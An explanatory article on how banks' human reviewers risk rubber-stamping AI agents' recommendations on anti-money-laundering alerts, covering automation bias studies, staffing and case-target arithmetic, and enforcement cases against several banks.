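# Rubber-stamped sign-off when AI agents prepare financial crime cases

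## How an alert is investigated, drafted and signed

Money laundering means passing the proceeds of crime through accounts and businesses until they look lawful. Governments require banks to watch for it. A bank's software scans transactions and issues an alert when a transaction or customer may be suspicious. A person then investigates the alert and decides whether it needs action. If the bank suspects financial crime, it must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the authorities.

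During 2025 and 2026, banks began to give much of this work to agents, AI systems that gather the evidence on an alert, draft the case file and recommend an outcome. A human reviewer usually still signs the outcome as a check on the agent, but how well this works depends on what the reviewer does before signing. Because most alerts are harmless and each now comes with a recommendation, a reviewer can usually sign without checking the case and nothing will seem to go wrong.

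### From the monitoring software to a decision

A hypothetical café deposits $9,100, $9,600, $8,900 and $9,400 in cash over eight days in July. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a business day, and a customer who splits deposits to stay under that threshold commits an offence called structuring. Monitoring rules therefore flag runs of deposits just below it. US banking regulators set common standards for their examiners through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), whose *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* gives the example of a filter for cash between $7,000 and $10,000. The café's deposits match such a filter, so the software issues an alert.

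That alert proves very little. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, and the banking regulators say in *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) that deposits near the threshold do not by themselves oblige a bank to report. The bank has to report only if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer arranged the deposits to avoid the rule. So someone has to find out whether the café has an innocent explanation.

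At first-level review (Level 1), an analyst opens the customer's file, the account history and any earlier alerts. The analyst checks whether the café banked as much cash last July and whether $37,000 in eight days fits a business of its size. If the answers are satisfactory, the analyst closes the alert, recording that it needs no further action. If not, the analyst escalates it to Level 2, where a more senior investigator examines counterparties, transaction history and outside sources. Sanction Scanner's *AML Alert Investigation Workflow*, a guide from a company that sells compliance software, puts the first level at five to ten minutes and the second at two to eight hours. Published times vary a good deal. Help Net Security's *CSI announces two AI-powered AML compliance and fraud detection solutions* (2025) quotes a Nasdaq report's figure of 30 to 70 minutes per alert, without separating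 the levels.

After Level 2, the findings go to a person or committee with the authority to file a SAR. FFIEC calls the decision to file "an inherently subjective judgment" and tells examiners to focus on how the bank makes it. The bank has 30 calendar days to file, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. This period starts when the bank has facts that give it reason for suspicion, usually after the software issues the alert.

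People outside the bank read SARs, but almost none of them see the record of a closed alert. In October 2025, FinCEN and the regulators told banks that they need not document a decision not to file a SAR, and that a short statement is usually enough if they choose to document it. A wrong closure, meaning an alert closed that should have been escalated, therefore tends to go unnoticed, because the customer does not complain and the authorities never learn about the case.

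In this older way of working, the analyst who signs off on closing an alert has also investigated it. The analyst may work hastily or reach the wrong conclusion, but can hardly write down why the café's cash is normal without having opened some of the café's records.

### The same alert with an agent

In October 2026 FIS, a US company that supplies banks with their core software, began selling an agent for these investigations to any US bank. FIS built the agent with support from Anthropic, whose Claude models it uses. Amalgamated Bank in New York, which helped to design the agent, is deploying it. According to FIS (2026), the agent first compares the alert with the customer's type, past activity and expected behaviour, and then assembles the evidence. FIS had announced in May 2026 that the agent also evaluates the activity against known typologies, the patterns that launderers commonly use.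 Among other things, FIS wants the agent to distinguish a seasonal rise in cash deposits from deposits kept deliberately below the reporting threshold, which is almost exactly the café's case.

The reviewer receives a file with three parts. The first is the evidence, with each statement linked to the record, document or cheque image behind it. The second is a narrative explaining what the evidence amounts to, and the third is the agent's recommendation to close or escalate the case. FIS says that no case can close without an analyst's explicit confirmation, and that the system logs the recommendation, the reasoning and the analyst's final decision. Genpact, an outsourcing company, has launched a similar product. The Paypers' *Genpact launches banking analyst suite for AML reviews* describes how it recommends a next step with a written rationale, keeps an audit trail and requires an analyst's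 approval before any regulated action.

The human reviewer still has to open the links, judge whether the facts support the verdict, look for anything the file leaves out, and then sign or refuse. The links make it much easier to check what is in the file, such as whether the July deposits happened and whether the café took in similar sums a year before. But they don't reveal omissions, such as a second account that the agent never searched. The FIS agent also works out what is normal for the customer before it collects the evidence, so a mistake at that first step could affect both the verdict and the material a reviewer would use to test it.

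Starling, a UK bank, may have gone further. Its agent takes an alert from the monitoring system, investigates it, writes the audit trail and issues a decision, all within 17 seconds. The trade publication The Paypers (2026) reports that the bank has not disclosed how far humans review those decisions. It has also not published its alert volumes, its false-positive rates or how long investigations took before the agent. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the agent drafts a decision for someone to sign or closes the alert itself. The consultancy KPMG asserts in *Scaling agentic AI in financial compliance* that regulators will not accept AI as the final actor on a case. This is KPMG's reading of regulators, and Starling has not disclosed enough to test it.

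Starling has a particular reason to want controls that keep up with its growth. It grew from about 43,000 customers in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2023. In 2024, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority fined it £29 million for failings in sanctions screening and for opening accounts for high-risk customers after agreeing not to.

### Claims about time saved

Amalgamated Bank expects the FIS agent to cut Level 1 review time by more than 90 percent, Level 2 investigation time by about 98 percent and the time spent writing SAR narratives by more than 80 percent. The bank projected these savings by comparing its present workflows with what it expects the agent to do, and The Paypers (2026) points out in its report on the FIS launch that nobody has measured them in live use. In late November, PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic's Claude to Work* still gave the 98 percent figure as a projection.

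FIS gives the percentages without the starting times, so it is hard to say how many minutes would remain. Sanction Scanner's times allow a rough guess, though they come from another company. A 90 percent cut would turn a first pass of five to ten minutes into 30 to 60 seconds. A 98 percent cut would turn two to eight hours of investigation into about two and a half to ten minutes. In a minute, a reviewer can read the summary of the café's case but would struggle to open the four deposits and last year's statements as well.

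McKinsey, a consultancy that works on such projects for banks, gave figures well below 98 percent in October 2026. According to The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks' transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%*, McKinsey estimates that agents could reduce the human effort in these investigations by 30 to 50 percent, and says it has seen banks cut human processing time by more than 40 percent. It also found that the agents' reports were more complete than analysts' reports when measured against predefined checklists, though a report can fill in every item on a checklist and still reach the wrong conclusion. *McKinsey* (2026), from the Vietnamese business site CafeF, adds that productivity roughly doubled in projects McKinsey took part in, and that these results rest mainly on the firm's own experience at European banks in 2025 and 2026. The figures therefore describe real deployments,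 but McKinsey chose which ones to report and has an interest in more such projects.

According to CafeF's summary of McKinsey's findings, AI did better on tasks that data can readily verify than on those that need judgement, such as deciding whether a customer's behaviour is plausible, which is the whole question in the café's case. This difference matters more for the reviewer than the savings do. AI also does not always give the same answer to the same input. The Tribune's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption* reports that McKinsey found consistency of between 72 and 100 percent across published evaluations, so the weakest system gave a different answer about one time in four.

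The same report from The Tribune shows that the pressure on reviewers comes from the cost of their time. McKinsey estimates that human oversight accounts for 70 to 75 percent of the variable running cost when an agent performs a customer service task in banking. If alert review is similar, reviewers' time is the largest remaining place to save money once an agent has taken over the gathering and writing.

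### Automation bias, complacency and rubber-stamping

Psychologists were studying people who supervise machines long before banks had agents. Their main term is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of examining the evidence oneself. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies of it and distinguishes two errors. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice without checking it against other information. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no warning.

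Both errors can happen in the café's case. Suppose the agent recommends closure on the ground that the café is always busy in July, but last July's takings were only a third as large. A reviewer who signs without checking last July's takings commits the first error. If the figures are right but the owner has been making similar deposits into a second account that the file does not mention, a reviewer who never considers other accounts commits the second. The two errors tend to occur together when an agent prepares the case, because monitoring software that misses something simply raises no alert, whereas an agent that misses something still writes a recommendation based on the remaining evidence.

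Complacency, a term related to automation bias, means paying too little attention to a machine because it seems reliable. Researchers disagree about whether the two are distinct. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues link automation bias to incorrect advice and complacency to missing advice in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) proposes one model for both, and reports that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Romeo and Conti use the words interchangeably. The distinction has some practical use for someone running a review, because a reviewer who has stopped looking may need fewer competing tasks, while one who looks but still defers to the verdict may need a different remedy.

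Rubber-stamping is signing an outcome without an examination that could have changed it. Unlike the two psychological terms, it describes what a reviewer did, not why. The distinction matters because, as Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue, behaviour that looks "over-reliant" can have several causes, and the usual remedies, training and changes of procedure, do not address all of them. A reviewer may sign blindly because they trust the agent, are tired, or have a daily target that leaves no time to examine the case.

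Under this definition, a sign-off can be tested by asking whether the reviewer would have decided differently had the evidence been different. If last July's figures in the bank's own records changed but the agent's summary and its verdict on the café did not, a reviewer who opened those records would sign with one set of figures and refuse with the other, while a reviewer who read only the summary would sign both times, however attentively they read it.

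A closure can therefore be correct and still be a rubber stamp, if the reviewer would have signed whatever the evidence showed. A reviewer who studies the records properly but misjudges them has not rubber-stamped the case. The result of the test also depends on which evidence one imagines changing. Almost any reviewer would react if the summary mentioned a payment to a sanctioned company. It is harder, and more useful, to establish whether a change in the underlying records would have reached the reviewer at all.

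### A hypothetical review team

In a hypothetical example with assumed figures, a bank's monitoring software issues 1,000 alerts a day, of which 40 deserve escalation. The agent recommends escalating 100 and closing the other 900.

| Agent's verdict | Deserve escalation | Do not deserve it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate | 36 | 64 | 100 |
| Close | 4 | 896 | 900 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

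Ten reviewers sign the outcomes. Each works seven hours a day and is expected to finish 100 alerts in that time, a number called the case target. That allows 4.2 minutes per alert. Reviewing an alert from the evidence alone, without the verdict, takes 12 minutes.

The 96 percent share of harmless alerts is close to figures cited in the industry. FIS gives false-positive rates of 90 to 95 percent and Help Net Security gives a rate above 95 percent, though not all firms count false positives the same way. The agent's error rate is not based on any supplier's data. The table also assumes that someone could look up the right answer for each alert, but real banks have no such record.

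This agent is good by most standards: it finds nine in ten of the alerts that matter, and only one in 225 of its recommended closures is wrong. If reviewers sign every closure, though, the bank misses four cases a day, or 1,000 over a year of 250 working days. Level 2 investigators waste time re-examining the 64 needless escalations, but normally nobody re-examines a wrong closure.

With this agent, a manager can learn very little about whether reviewers are rubber-stamping from the agreement rate, the share of verdicts that they confirm. Reviewers who corrected every error would confirm 896 of the 900 recommended closures, or 99.6 percent, while reviewers who never opened a record would confirm 100 percent. A bank should expect high agreement when the advice is mostly right. Romeo and Conti describe appropriate reliance as following a machine when it is accurate and declining to when it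 isn't, but an agreement rate counts confirmations of correct and incorrect advice together.

Looking at individual reviewers does not help much to detect rubber-stamping. Each reviewer handles about 90 recommended closures a day and sees a wrong one every two and a half days on average. If the errors fall at random, even an ideal reviewer will have no wrong closure to overturn in about one week in seven, and will then look the same as a colleague who signed everything unread.

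The agreement rate for all verdicts can mislead in the other direction. Suppose the team examines the recommended escalations with care, overturns all 64 needless ones, and signs every closure blindly. It then agrees with the agent on 93.6 percent of alerts, close to the 93.2 percent an ideal team would reach. Its catch rate, the share of the agent's wrong verdicts that reviewers overturn, is also high, at 64 of 68, or 94 percent. But its catch rate on closures alone is zero, because it misses all four wrong ones.

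## Setting case targets and staffing

Each reviewer on the hypothetical team has to finish 100 alerts in a seven-hour day. The bank could have set that target by timing how long a person needs to read the evidence on an alert, or by dividing its 1,000 daily alerts among the ten reviewers it already employs, without measuring how long a review takes.

A bank with more alerts than its staff can examine has to hire more people or leave some alerts without a proper examination. US enforcement records show banks suppressing alerts so that no investigator sees them, leaving alerts in a queue with nobody assigned, and closing alerts too fast to examine them. All three practices lead to suspicious activity being reported late or not at all, but only the third is rubber-stamping. Better review screens or reviewer training would not fix the first two, because nobody signs off on those alerts.

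### Closing alerts too fast

The clearest public example comes from a bank that didn't use AI agents. In 2021, FinCEN fined CommunityBank of Texas for willful violations of the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering, between at least 2015 and 2019. According to FinCEN's order, three analysts each reviewed about 100 alerts a day. They often closed alerts without looking at the supporting documents, and they reused a preset reason to explain the closures. They also checked one another's work. The bank failed to file at least 17 required suspicious activity reports.

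An analyst who reviews 100 alerts in seven hours without a break has 4.2 minutes for each, the same as the hypothetical team allows. The Texas analysts had to find the records themselves in that time, which helps explain why they skipped them. A preset reason also lets an analyst complete the file without learning anything about the customer.

The mutual checking could have caught this, but the checkers had little time or incentive to be strict. Each had about 100 alerts of their own to finish, and checking a colleague's closures took time from the same day. A strict checker would also have had to criticize habits that all three shared, knowing that the same colleagues would soon be checking the checker's own files. So although the bank had a second person review its closures, that review could easily be as quick as the first.

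The closures that analysts signed without opening the documents were rubber stamps. The analysts skipped the documents often but not always, so some of the other closures were presumably real decisions, though nobody outside the bank can say how many.

The harm is also hard to express in one number. FinCEN counts hundreds of unreported suspicious transactions worth millions of dollars, connected to tax evasion, illegal gambling, money laundering and other crimes. This is consistent with 17 missing reports, since one SAR can cover many transactions. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, says the bank failed to file timely and complete SARs on about $100 million of suspicious activity (OCC, 2021). This much larger figure also includes activity that the bank reported late or incompletely. The bank paid $8 million in all, including the OCC's $1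 million penalty.

Lack of time doesn't explain everything that went wrong. The bank failed to report suspicious transactions even after it learned that certain customers were the subjects of criminal investigations. An analyst doesn't need more time with the bank statements to see that such a customer deserves a closer look. More staff might have opened more documents, but the bank also needed someone to act on what it already knew.

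The same behaviour would be harder to spot with an agent. An examiner who sees the same sentence on hundreds of closures has a reason to ask questions. But an agent writes a new explanation for each alert, including the customer's name and figures, so a team's files can look just as varied when nobody on the team has read them.

### Suppressing alerts

U.S. Bank limited the number of alerts its monitoring software could issue based on how many staff it had. FinCEN penalised the bank in 2018. In 2020 it fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer for failing to prevent the violations, so a manager who limits alerts to fit the headcount can be fined personally.

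Such a cap differs from an ordinary threshold. If software issues an alert for every transaction that scores above 80, twice as many such transactions will produce twice as many alerts. If it issues only the 1,000 highest-scoring alerts a day, the extra transactions push lower-scoring ones off the list and the total stays at 1,000. A manager who watches only the team's workload will not notice the increase.

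Bank of America's software kept suspicious activity from investigators in a different way. In October 2026, the bank admitted in FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026) that it had violated the BSA. FinCEN, the OCC and the Treasury's sanctions office together imposed more than $1.21 billion in penalties. The bank's monitoring system, Event Processor, scored each alert and grouped the alerts by customer. According to Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America Demonstrates That Core AML Violations Remain* (2026), the system opened a case for an investigator only when a group reached 20 points within 13 months. The bank had originally set that threshold by "stakeholder judgment". Some high-risk factors earned only one point each, so a customer could collect 19 such points within 13 months without the system opening a case.

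The bank had good evidence that this threshold was too high. A bank has to set some threshold, and it can defend one if testing finds almost nothing reportable below it. But between 38 and 45 percent of the groups that scored just below 20 led to a SAR when tested.

In 2021, the bank recalibrated the system, which on balance lowered the weight it gave to risks. Legal 500 reports that the bank described the aim as "case load reduction" with a "permissible" loss of SARs, meaning that it expected to miss some suspicious activity reports and accepted this in return for a smaller workload. Separately, in 2023, the bank's head of financial crimes had a senior manager repeat a test that had produced unwelcome results, and the new test's conclusion was that the system was "working as intended".

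The bank finally lowered the threshold in December 2023. It projected that investigations would double and that it would need about 750 more staff. UA.News' *Bank of America was fined $1.2 billion for systemic violations of financial* (2026) puts the expected increase at about 16,000 investigations a month. That is about 21 a month for each new employee, or roughly one every working day. This pace is believable for full investigations, which can take several hours each, and it suggests that the bank knew fairly well how many staff it needed to do them properly. A one-time review of past activity then found nearly 8,900 missed SARs covering nearly $4 billion.

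FinCEN found that the bank had probably saved hundreds of millions of dollars in compliance costs. Assuming each employee costs $100,000 a year, 750 employees would cost $75 million a year, so going without them for several years would save hundreds of millions.

Staff at Merrill Lynch, the bank's brokerage arm, had seen the same problem. According to InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine over missed*, the Securities and Exchange Commission found that internal analyses had shown since at least April 2020 that some groups below the threshold would have led to SARs. Merrill kept investigating only groups with 20 points or more until its parent changed the threshold.

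A hurried closure can also suppress later alerts. In *What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy*, Crowley and Priamursky (2026) describe how Bank of America's systems automatically released payments when an alert matched criteria that an analyst had earlier cleared as a false positive. One mistaken clearance could therefore release later matching payments without further human review. They say it is unclear whether the bank used AI, but the same risk would arise with any agent that treats its reviewers' past closures as a guide to new alerts.

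Automatic closing lies somewhere between suppression and rubber-stamping, because the alerts exist but no person signs them off. In May 2026, the OCC took action against Community Federal Savings Bank, finding that an automated triage system "auto-closed a very high percentage of all ingested alerts", including some that needed further review (quoted by the law firm Willkie, 2026). A bank could get much the same outcome if its reviewers signed every closure an agent prepared without reading it, but its log would show a human decision on each one. An examiner would probably find the automatic system's failure sooner, since nothing in its log suggests that a person reviewed the alerts.

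### Leaving alerts unassigned

Lowering a threshold helps only if somebody investigates the alerts that follow. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2024), issued to Bank of America that December, listed inappropriate thresholds and insufficient resources for investigations as separate failures. The bank neither admitted nor denied those findings. Crowley and Priamursky, citing the OCC's order of October 2026, report that in 2024 the bank had 200,000 system-generated alerts with no assigned investigator. The bank had lowered its threshold only the previous December, so some of those alerts may have been for activity that the old threshold would have missed.

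The number of people needed to clear such a backlog depends almost entirely on how long each alert takes. At ten minutes each, 200,000 alerts would occupy 19 people for a year of 250 seven-hour days, and at two hours each they would occupy 229. Without an estimate of the time per alert, a bank can tell little from the number of alerts about how far behind it is.

Published accounts of the 2026 order disagree on what another figure measures. Crowley and Priamursky write that from 2019 to 2023, between 18 and 44 percent of the suspicious activity that the system captured was never investigated. *AML Regulatory Roundup* (2026), which their firm, Lowenstein Sandler, published on the same day, says the bank failed to file SARs on 18 to 44 percent of potentially suspicious activity. It attributes this to the bank having too few investigators for its open cases and to automated systems that failed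 to create cases when they should have.

These are different measurements, because an alert that nobody investigated may not have warranted a SAR, and an investigator can examine a case fully and wrongly decide not to file. The second version also combines suppressed activity with activity stuck in a queue, so it can't show how much of the shortfall came from having too few investigators. Until someone checks which wording matches the OCC's order, the range is weak evidence about staffing. It is also a different figure from FinCEN's 38 to 45 percent, which covers only groups just below the threshold.

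Bank of America says it devoted substantial money and staff to the regulators' concerns, according to Khaama Press' *Bank of America Faces $1.21 Billion in US Penalties Over Suspicious Transactions*. That may well be true, but the OCC still found serious problems after its 2024 order. A bank that hires heavily can still be short of investigators if it is also uncovering years of neglected activity.

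A bank can still count its unassigned alerts, unlike those it has wrongly closed. A manager can report the backlog, sort it by risk and hire people to work through it.

### How little the records show about quotas

There is little direct public evidence that banks set quotas and that these quotas cause rubber-stamping. The Texas case gives a rate of about 100 alerts a day but does not establish that a manager demanded it. The Bank of America findings concern the whole bank's caseload. Neither case documents an hourly quota for individual reviewers or a bonus tied to closures, and neither includes an analyst's testimony about working under such a system.

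Pressure can exist without any of these. Three analysts who share 300 alerts a day know that each must close 100 to avoid a backlog. Good evidence about quotas would have to come from inside banks, from performance scorecards, pay plans and interviews with people who have done the work. For now, the enforcement cases support only the conclusion that understaffed banks have accepted closures without proper examination and that their managers either did not notice or did not stop it. Experiments can test more directly whether time pressure causes inadequate examination.

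### Calculating the number of reviewers

The basic staffing calculation is short:

reviewers = alerts × minutes per alert ÷ productive minutes per reviewer

The hypothetical team has 1,000 alerts a day, and each reviewer has seven hours, or 420 minutes. At 4.2 minutes per alert, the bank needs ten reviewers, which is how many it has. But the bank may have calculated the 4.2 minutes from the number of reviewers, and the spreadsheet would look the same. In that case, nobody has checked what a reviewer can do in 4.2 minutes.

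To base a target on the evidence, the bank has to start with what a reviewer must read. If the agent recommends closure for the café's July deposits, a reviewer using the agent's links might need two minutes to compare the four deposits with the account statement and two more to check last July's takings. Searching for other accounts that belong to the owner could take another two. Comparing all this with the customer's file and recording the outcome would take a minute each, for a total of eight minutes. These times are assumptions, but a bank could replace them with its own by timing experienced reviewers as they work through a few dozen alerts with no target to meet.

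Suppose reviewers typically spend eight minutes on each of the 900 recommended closures, and 12 minutes, the time a review from the evidence alone requires, on each of the 100 recommended escalations. The daily work is then 7,200 plus 1,200 minutes, or an average of 8.4 minutes per alert. The bank needs 20 reviewers, each with a target of 50 alerts a day.

| Where the minutes come from | Minutes per alert | Alerts per reviewer per day | Reviewers needed |
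|---|---|---|---|
| Review from the evidence alone | 12 | 35 | 29 |
| Agent's file, with the evidence opened | 8.4 | 50 | 20 |
| Present headcount | 4.2 | 100 | 10 |
| A projected 90 percent saving on 12 minutes | 1.2 | 350 | 3 |

On these assumptions the agent is worth having, since it reduces the team the bank needs from 29 to 20. But the bank employs ten. If those ten spend the full 12 minutes on each recommended escalation, they have 3,000 minutes left for 900 closures, or three minutes and 20 seconds each. That would be enough time to check the deposits and part of last year's statement, and they would probably drop the search for a second account first. The agent's four wrong closures a day are all among those 900 alerts.

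By the same formula, the 300 alerts a day in the Texas case would need 3.6 to 7.1 analysts, using Sanction Scanner's figure of five to ten minutes for a first-level review. On the lowest estimate, the bank was less than one analyst short. A staffing gap can therefore look small in a budget and still leave analysts too little time to open the documents, especially if the five-minute figure assumes simple alerts.

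Seven productive hours a day is also a generous assumption. If breaks, training, meetings and slow systems take an hour, 360 minutes remain and the bank needs 24 reviewers a day instead of 20. If each person also works only 220 of the year's 250 working days because of holidays and illness, the bank needs 27 on its payroll. If a bank leaves out these allowances, its reviewers will have to spend less time on each alert.

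A target based on average times can also leave reviewers too little time on days with more hard alerts than usual. The eight-minute average for a closure might reflect 90% of closures taking five minutes and 10% taking 35. On a typical day, a reviewer with a target of 50 alerts would get five escalations and 45 closures, and four or five of the closures would be hard. If nine are hard, they take 315 minutes and the escalations take another 60. That leaves 45 minutes for the other 36 closures, or 75 seconds each.

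Any one reviewer has about a 3 percent chance of such a day if hard alerts arrive at random. In a team of 20, at least one reviewer would have one on nearly half of all working days. A weekly target would even out some of the variation. A better option is for the bank to credit hard alerts with more minutes than easy ones, so that a reviewer who gets nine hard alerts doesn't fall behind. It would need to set those minutes by the type of alert and the records involved. If it used the agent's confidence in its verdict instead, alerts that the agent had confidently misjudged would get the least time.

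### When projected savings become the target

Suppliers and banks usually describe an agent's benefits as a percentage of time saved, which a finance department can easily turn into a budget. Amalgamated Bank, for instance, projects that FIS's agent will cut first-level review time by more than 90 percent. If the hypothetical bank assumed a 90 percent cut to its 12-minute review, it would allow 1.2 minutes per alert, raise the target to 350 alerts a day and keep three reviewers.

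The flaw is that an agent saves only some kinds of work. It can find the statements and write the narrative, but a reviewer who still does the reading needs about as long for it as before. In the example, the agent saves four of the 12 minutes on a closure and 30 percent of the team's time overall. McKinsey estimates savings of 30 to 50 percent of human effort in these investigations, so the example is at the bottom of that range. Even a 50 percent saving would leave six minutes per alert and require 15 reviewers. To save 90 percent, the bank would also have to remove most of the reading, which is the main reason for having a reviewer.

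Once such a target is in place, the bank cannot tell from its own log whether reviewers have enough time. After three months, the log would show three reviewers finishing 1,000 alerts a day and agreeing with the agent almost every time. Reviewers who sign everything unread would produce the same log, because it does not show missed cases. Management could reasonably take it as proof that 1.2 minutes per alert is enough, and would then see no reason to lower the target.

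The decision may also be hard to reverse. The bank can dismiss seven of its ten reviewers in a month, but replacing them means recruiting and training people who can recognise money laundering. If a problem emerges before the replacements are ready, the bank will have a queue of neglected alerts and too few reviewers to clear it.

A bank could object that the extra reviewers aren't worth their cost. Expanding the team from three reviewers to 20 would cost $1.7 million a year, assuming $100,000 per reviewer. The agent makes about 1,000 wrong closures a year. If the smaller team caught none of them and the larger team caught all of them, each catch would cost $1,700, or $3,400 if the larger team caught half. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that is good value, which depends on what the cases turn out to be. A bank that decides against hiring more reviewers should at least record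 that it has chosen to let software close alerts, and should not count hurried sign-off by three people as a control.

It is safer for the bank to introduce the agent without changing the case target at first. Before it removes any posts, the bank can then measure how long reviewers take when they do open the evidence and how many of the agent's errors they catch. This delays the savings by some months, but it lets the bank base the new target on its own alerts rather than on a supplier's projection from someone else's.

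### The case for having targets

Abolishing targets would not solve the problem, because slow work also does harm. While an alert waits, the customer can keep moving money, and a SAR that arrives months late is less useful to an investigator trying to trace the funds. Jenner & Block's *Fintech Focus* describes regulators' findings against Shinhan Bank America, whose "chronically understaff[ed]" compliance department built up a sizable backlog of alerts and could not file SARs on time.

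Managers also need an expected time per alert when they ask for staff. Without one, the head of the hypothetical team can say that everyone is busy but cannot show that 1,000 alerts need 20 people. Targets can also reveal uneven review times within a team. A reviewer who spends 40 minutes on a simple alert is not necessarily being careful, and may be delaying a more serious one.

According to Legal 500, Bank of America had no objective tolerance for missed cases for most of the period that FinCEN examined. It could count investigations and staff, but it had no agreed level of missed cases at which it would have to act. When managers have a case target without such a measure, the target is the only number they can improve, and they can always improve it by having people read less.

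The OCC's 2024 order requires regular reports to the board on any backlogs in monitoring or reporting, and written standards for how staff should handle different types of alert. It also requires the bank to document each decision on whether to file a SAR, including the key facts behind any decision not to. This documentation requirement goes further than the October 2025 guidance for banks in general. A bank under this kind of order has to allow time for the extra writing when it sets the minutes per alert, or reviewers will spend less time reading.

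A target also needs some spare capacity. Twenty reviewers who can each examine 50 alerts a day can keep up with 1,000. If alerts rise to 1,200 a day for one working week, the team ends the week 1,000 behind and stays behind unless it works faster or alerts fall below 1,000 a day. With 22 reviewers, the same week would leave a backlog of 500, which the team would clear in five working days once alerts returned to 1,000 a day.

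For larger surges, the bank should decide beforehand how to handle alerts that reviewers can't finish that day. Otherwise, reviewers will tend to fit them in by spending less time on each alert. Temporary staff can help, but they need as much time per alert and as much supervision as permanent staff, as the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase discovered when contractors cleared part of its backlog badly. The bank can also leave the surplus open, put the riskiest alerts first and report the size and age of the queue to the people who control the budget. That report may be uncomfortable to send, but the people who receive it can pay to fix the shortage.

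## What reviewers do with a conclusion already filled in

Even a reviewer who has time to open the evidence does so after reading the agent's conclusion. If the café's file recommends closure, the reviewer starts from closure and looks for a reason to disagree. Researchers have tested how starting from a given conclusion affects people's judgment, mostly with doctors but also with fraud analysts and bank staff. Wrong advice led many of the doctors to wrong answers, but estimates of how many vary enormously, partly because researchers count differently.

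### Counting the judgments that wrong advice overturns

A reviewer who signs a wrong closure might have closed the alert even without seeing the agent's verdict. To measure the verdict's effect, a bank has to know what the reviewer would have decided on their own.

Suppose the hypothetical bank picks 100 old alerts that it now knows deserved escalation. Reviewers first judge them from the evidence alone and escalate 70. A few weeks later they get the same alerts with a file from the agent that wrongly recommends closure. They now escalate 45, of which 42 are alerts they escalated before and three are alerts they had missed. They have reversed 28 of their 70 correct decisions, or 40 percent.

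This percentage leaves out the 30 alerts that the reviewers got wrong on their own, so it roughly measures the effect of the agent's verdict. But people also change their minds without advice, so a second group of reviewers should judge the alerts twice with no agent. If that group abandoned 10 percent of its right judgments the second time, the verdict would account for only about 30 of the 40 percentage points.

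Published studies often count something else. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an experiment on trainee doctors who read breast images, researchers counted every answer that matched the AI's wrong suggestion. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, an experiment on pathologists, divided the overturned judgments by all the judgments that participants made with the AI's help, including those where the AI was right. If the bank's test also contained 900 alerts with correct verdicts, its reviewers would get three very different results:

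| What the bank counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Right judgments that reviewers abandoned | 28 of 70 | 40% |
| Answers that match a wrong verdict | 55 of 100 | 55% |
| Abandoned right judgments among all reviews | 28 of 1,000 | 2.8% |

A supplier could quote the lowest figure and a critic the highest, and both would be describing the same reviewers truthfully.

### Doctors given wrong suggestions

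Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later documented it in medicine. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product but which the researchers had simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct so that the radiologists would trust them. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

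The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias in medicine. Even the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong. In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel). The table shows the results of both studies by reader experience.

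| Experience of reader | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Harmless brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Harmless brain scans rated unremarkable, false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

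The mammogram figures compare images with correct suggestions to images with wrong ones. The correct suggestions probably helped the radiologists, who might have scored below 80 percent alone. The fall of 37 to 60 points therefore probably overstates how many sound judgments they gave up. The brain-scan figures include a reading without AI, but each group made only 30 readings of the falsely marked scans. The very experienced readers called the scan unremarkable both times in 19 of their 30 readings, and one or two readers could easily have changed that result.

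Rosbach and colleagues used a real AI system that made its own mistakes. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with the AI's estimate on screen. The experts worked under a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The researchers checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25 percent, the level of tumour cells that a common DNA test needs.

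With the AI's help, the experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average. But in 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, an expert crossed the 25 percent line to agree with the AI, which introduced an error 38 times and corrected one 29 times.

The researchers divide the 38 errors by all 560 cases and report an automation bias rate of 7 percent. The share of right judgments that experts abandoned after wrong advice is higher, because in many of the 560 cases the AI was right or the expert had been wrong to begin with. If the expert had been right and the AI wrong in, say, 140 cases, that share would be 27 percent. Some experts would also have changed their judgment over the two weeks without any help, since estimates of this kind vary a good deal. Nobody in the study repeated the task without the AI, so their number is unknown.

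### Fraud analysts who see a risk score

Two experiments come closer to a bank's work because they tested professional fraud analysts on real payments. Both used the same three analysts and the same online retailer. The retailer's software scores each payment for risk, approves most automatically and rejects the riskiest, so analysts mainly see the uncertain ones in between.

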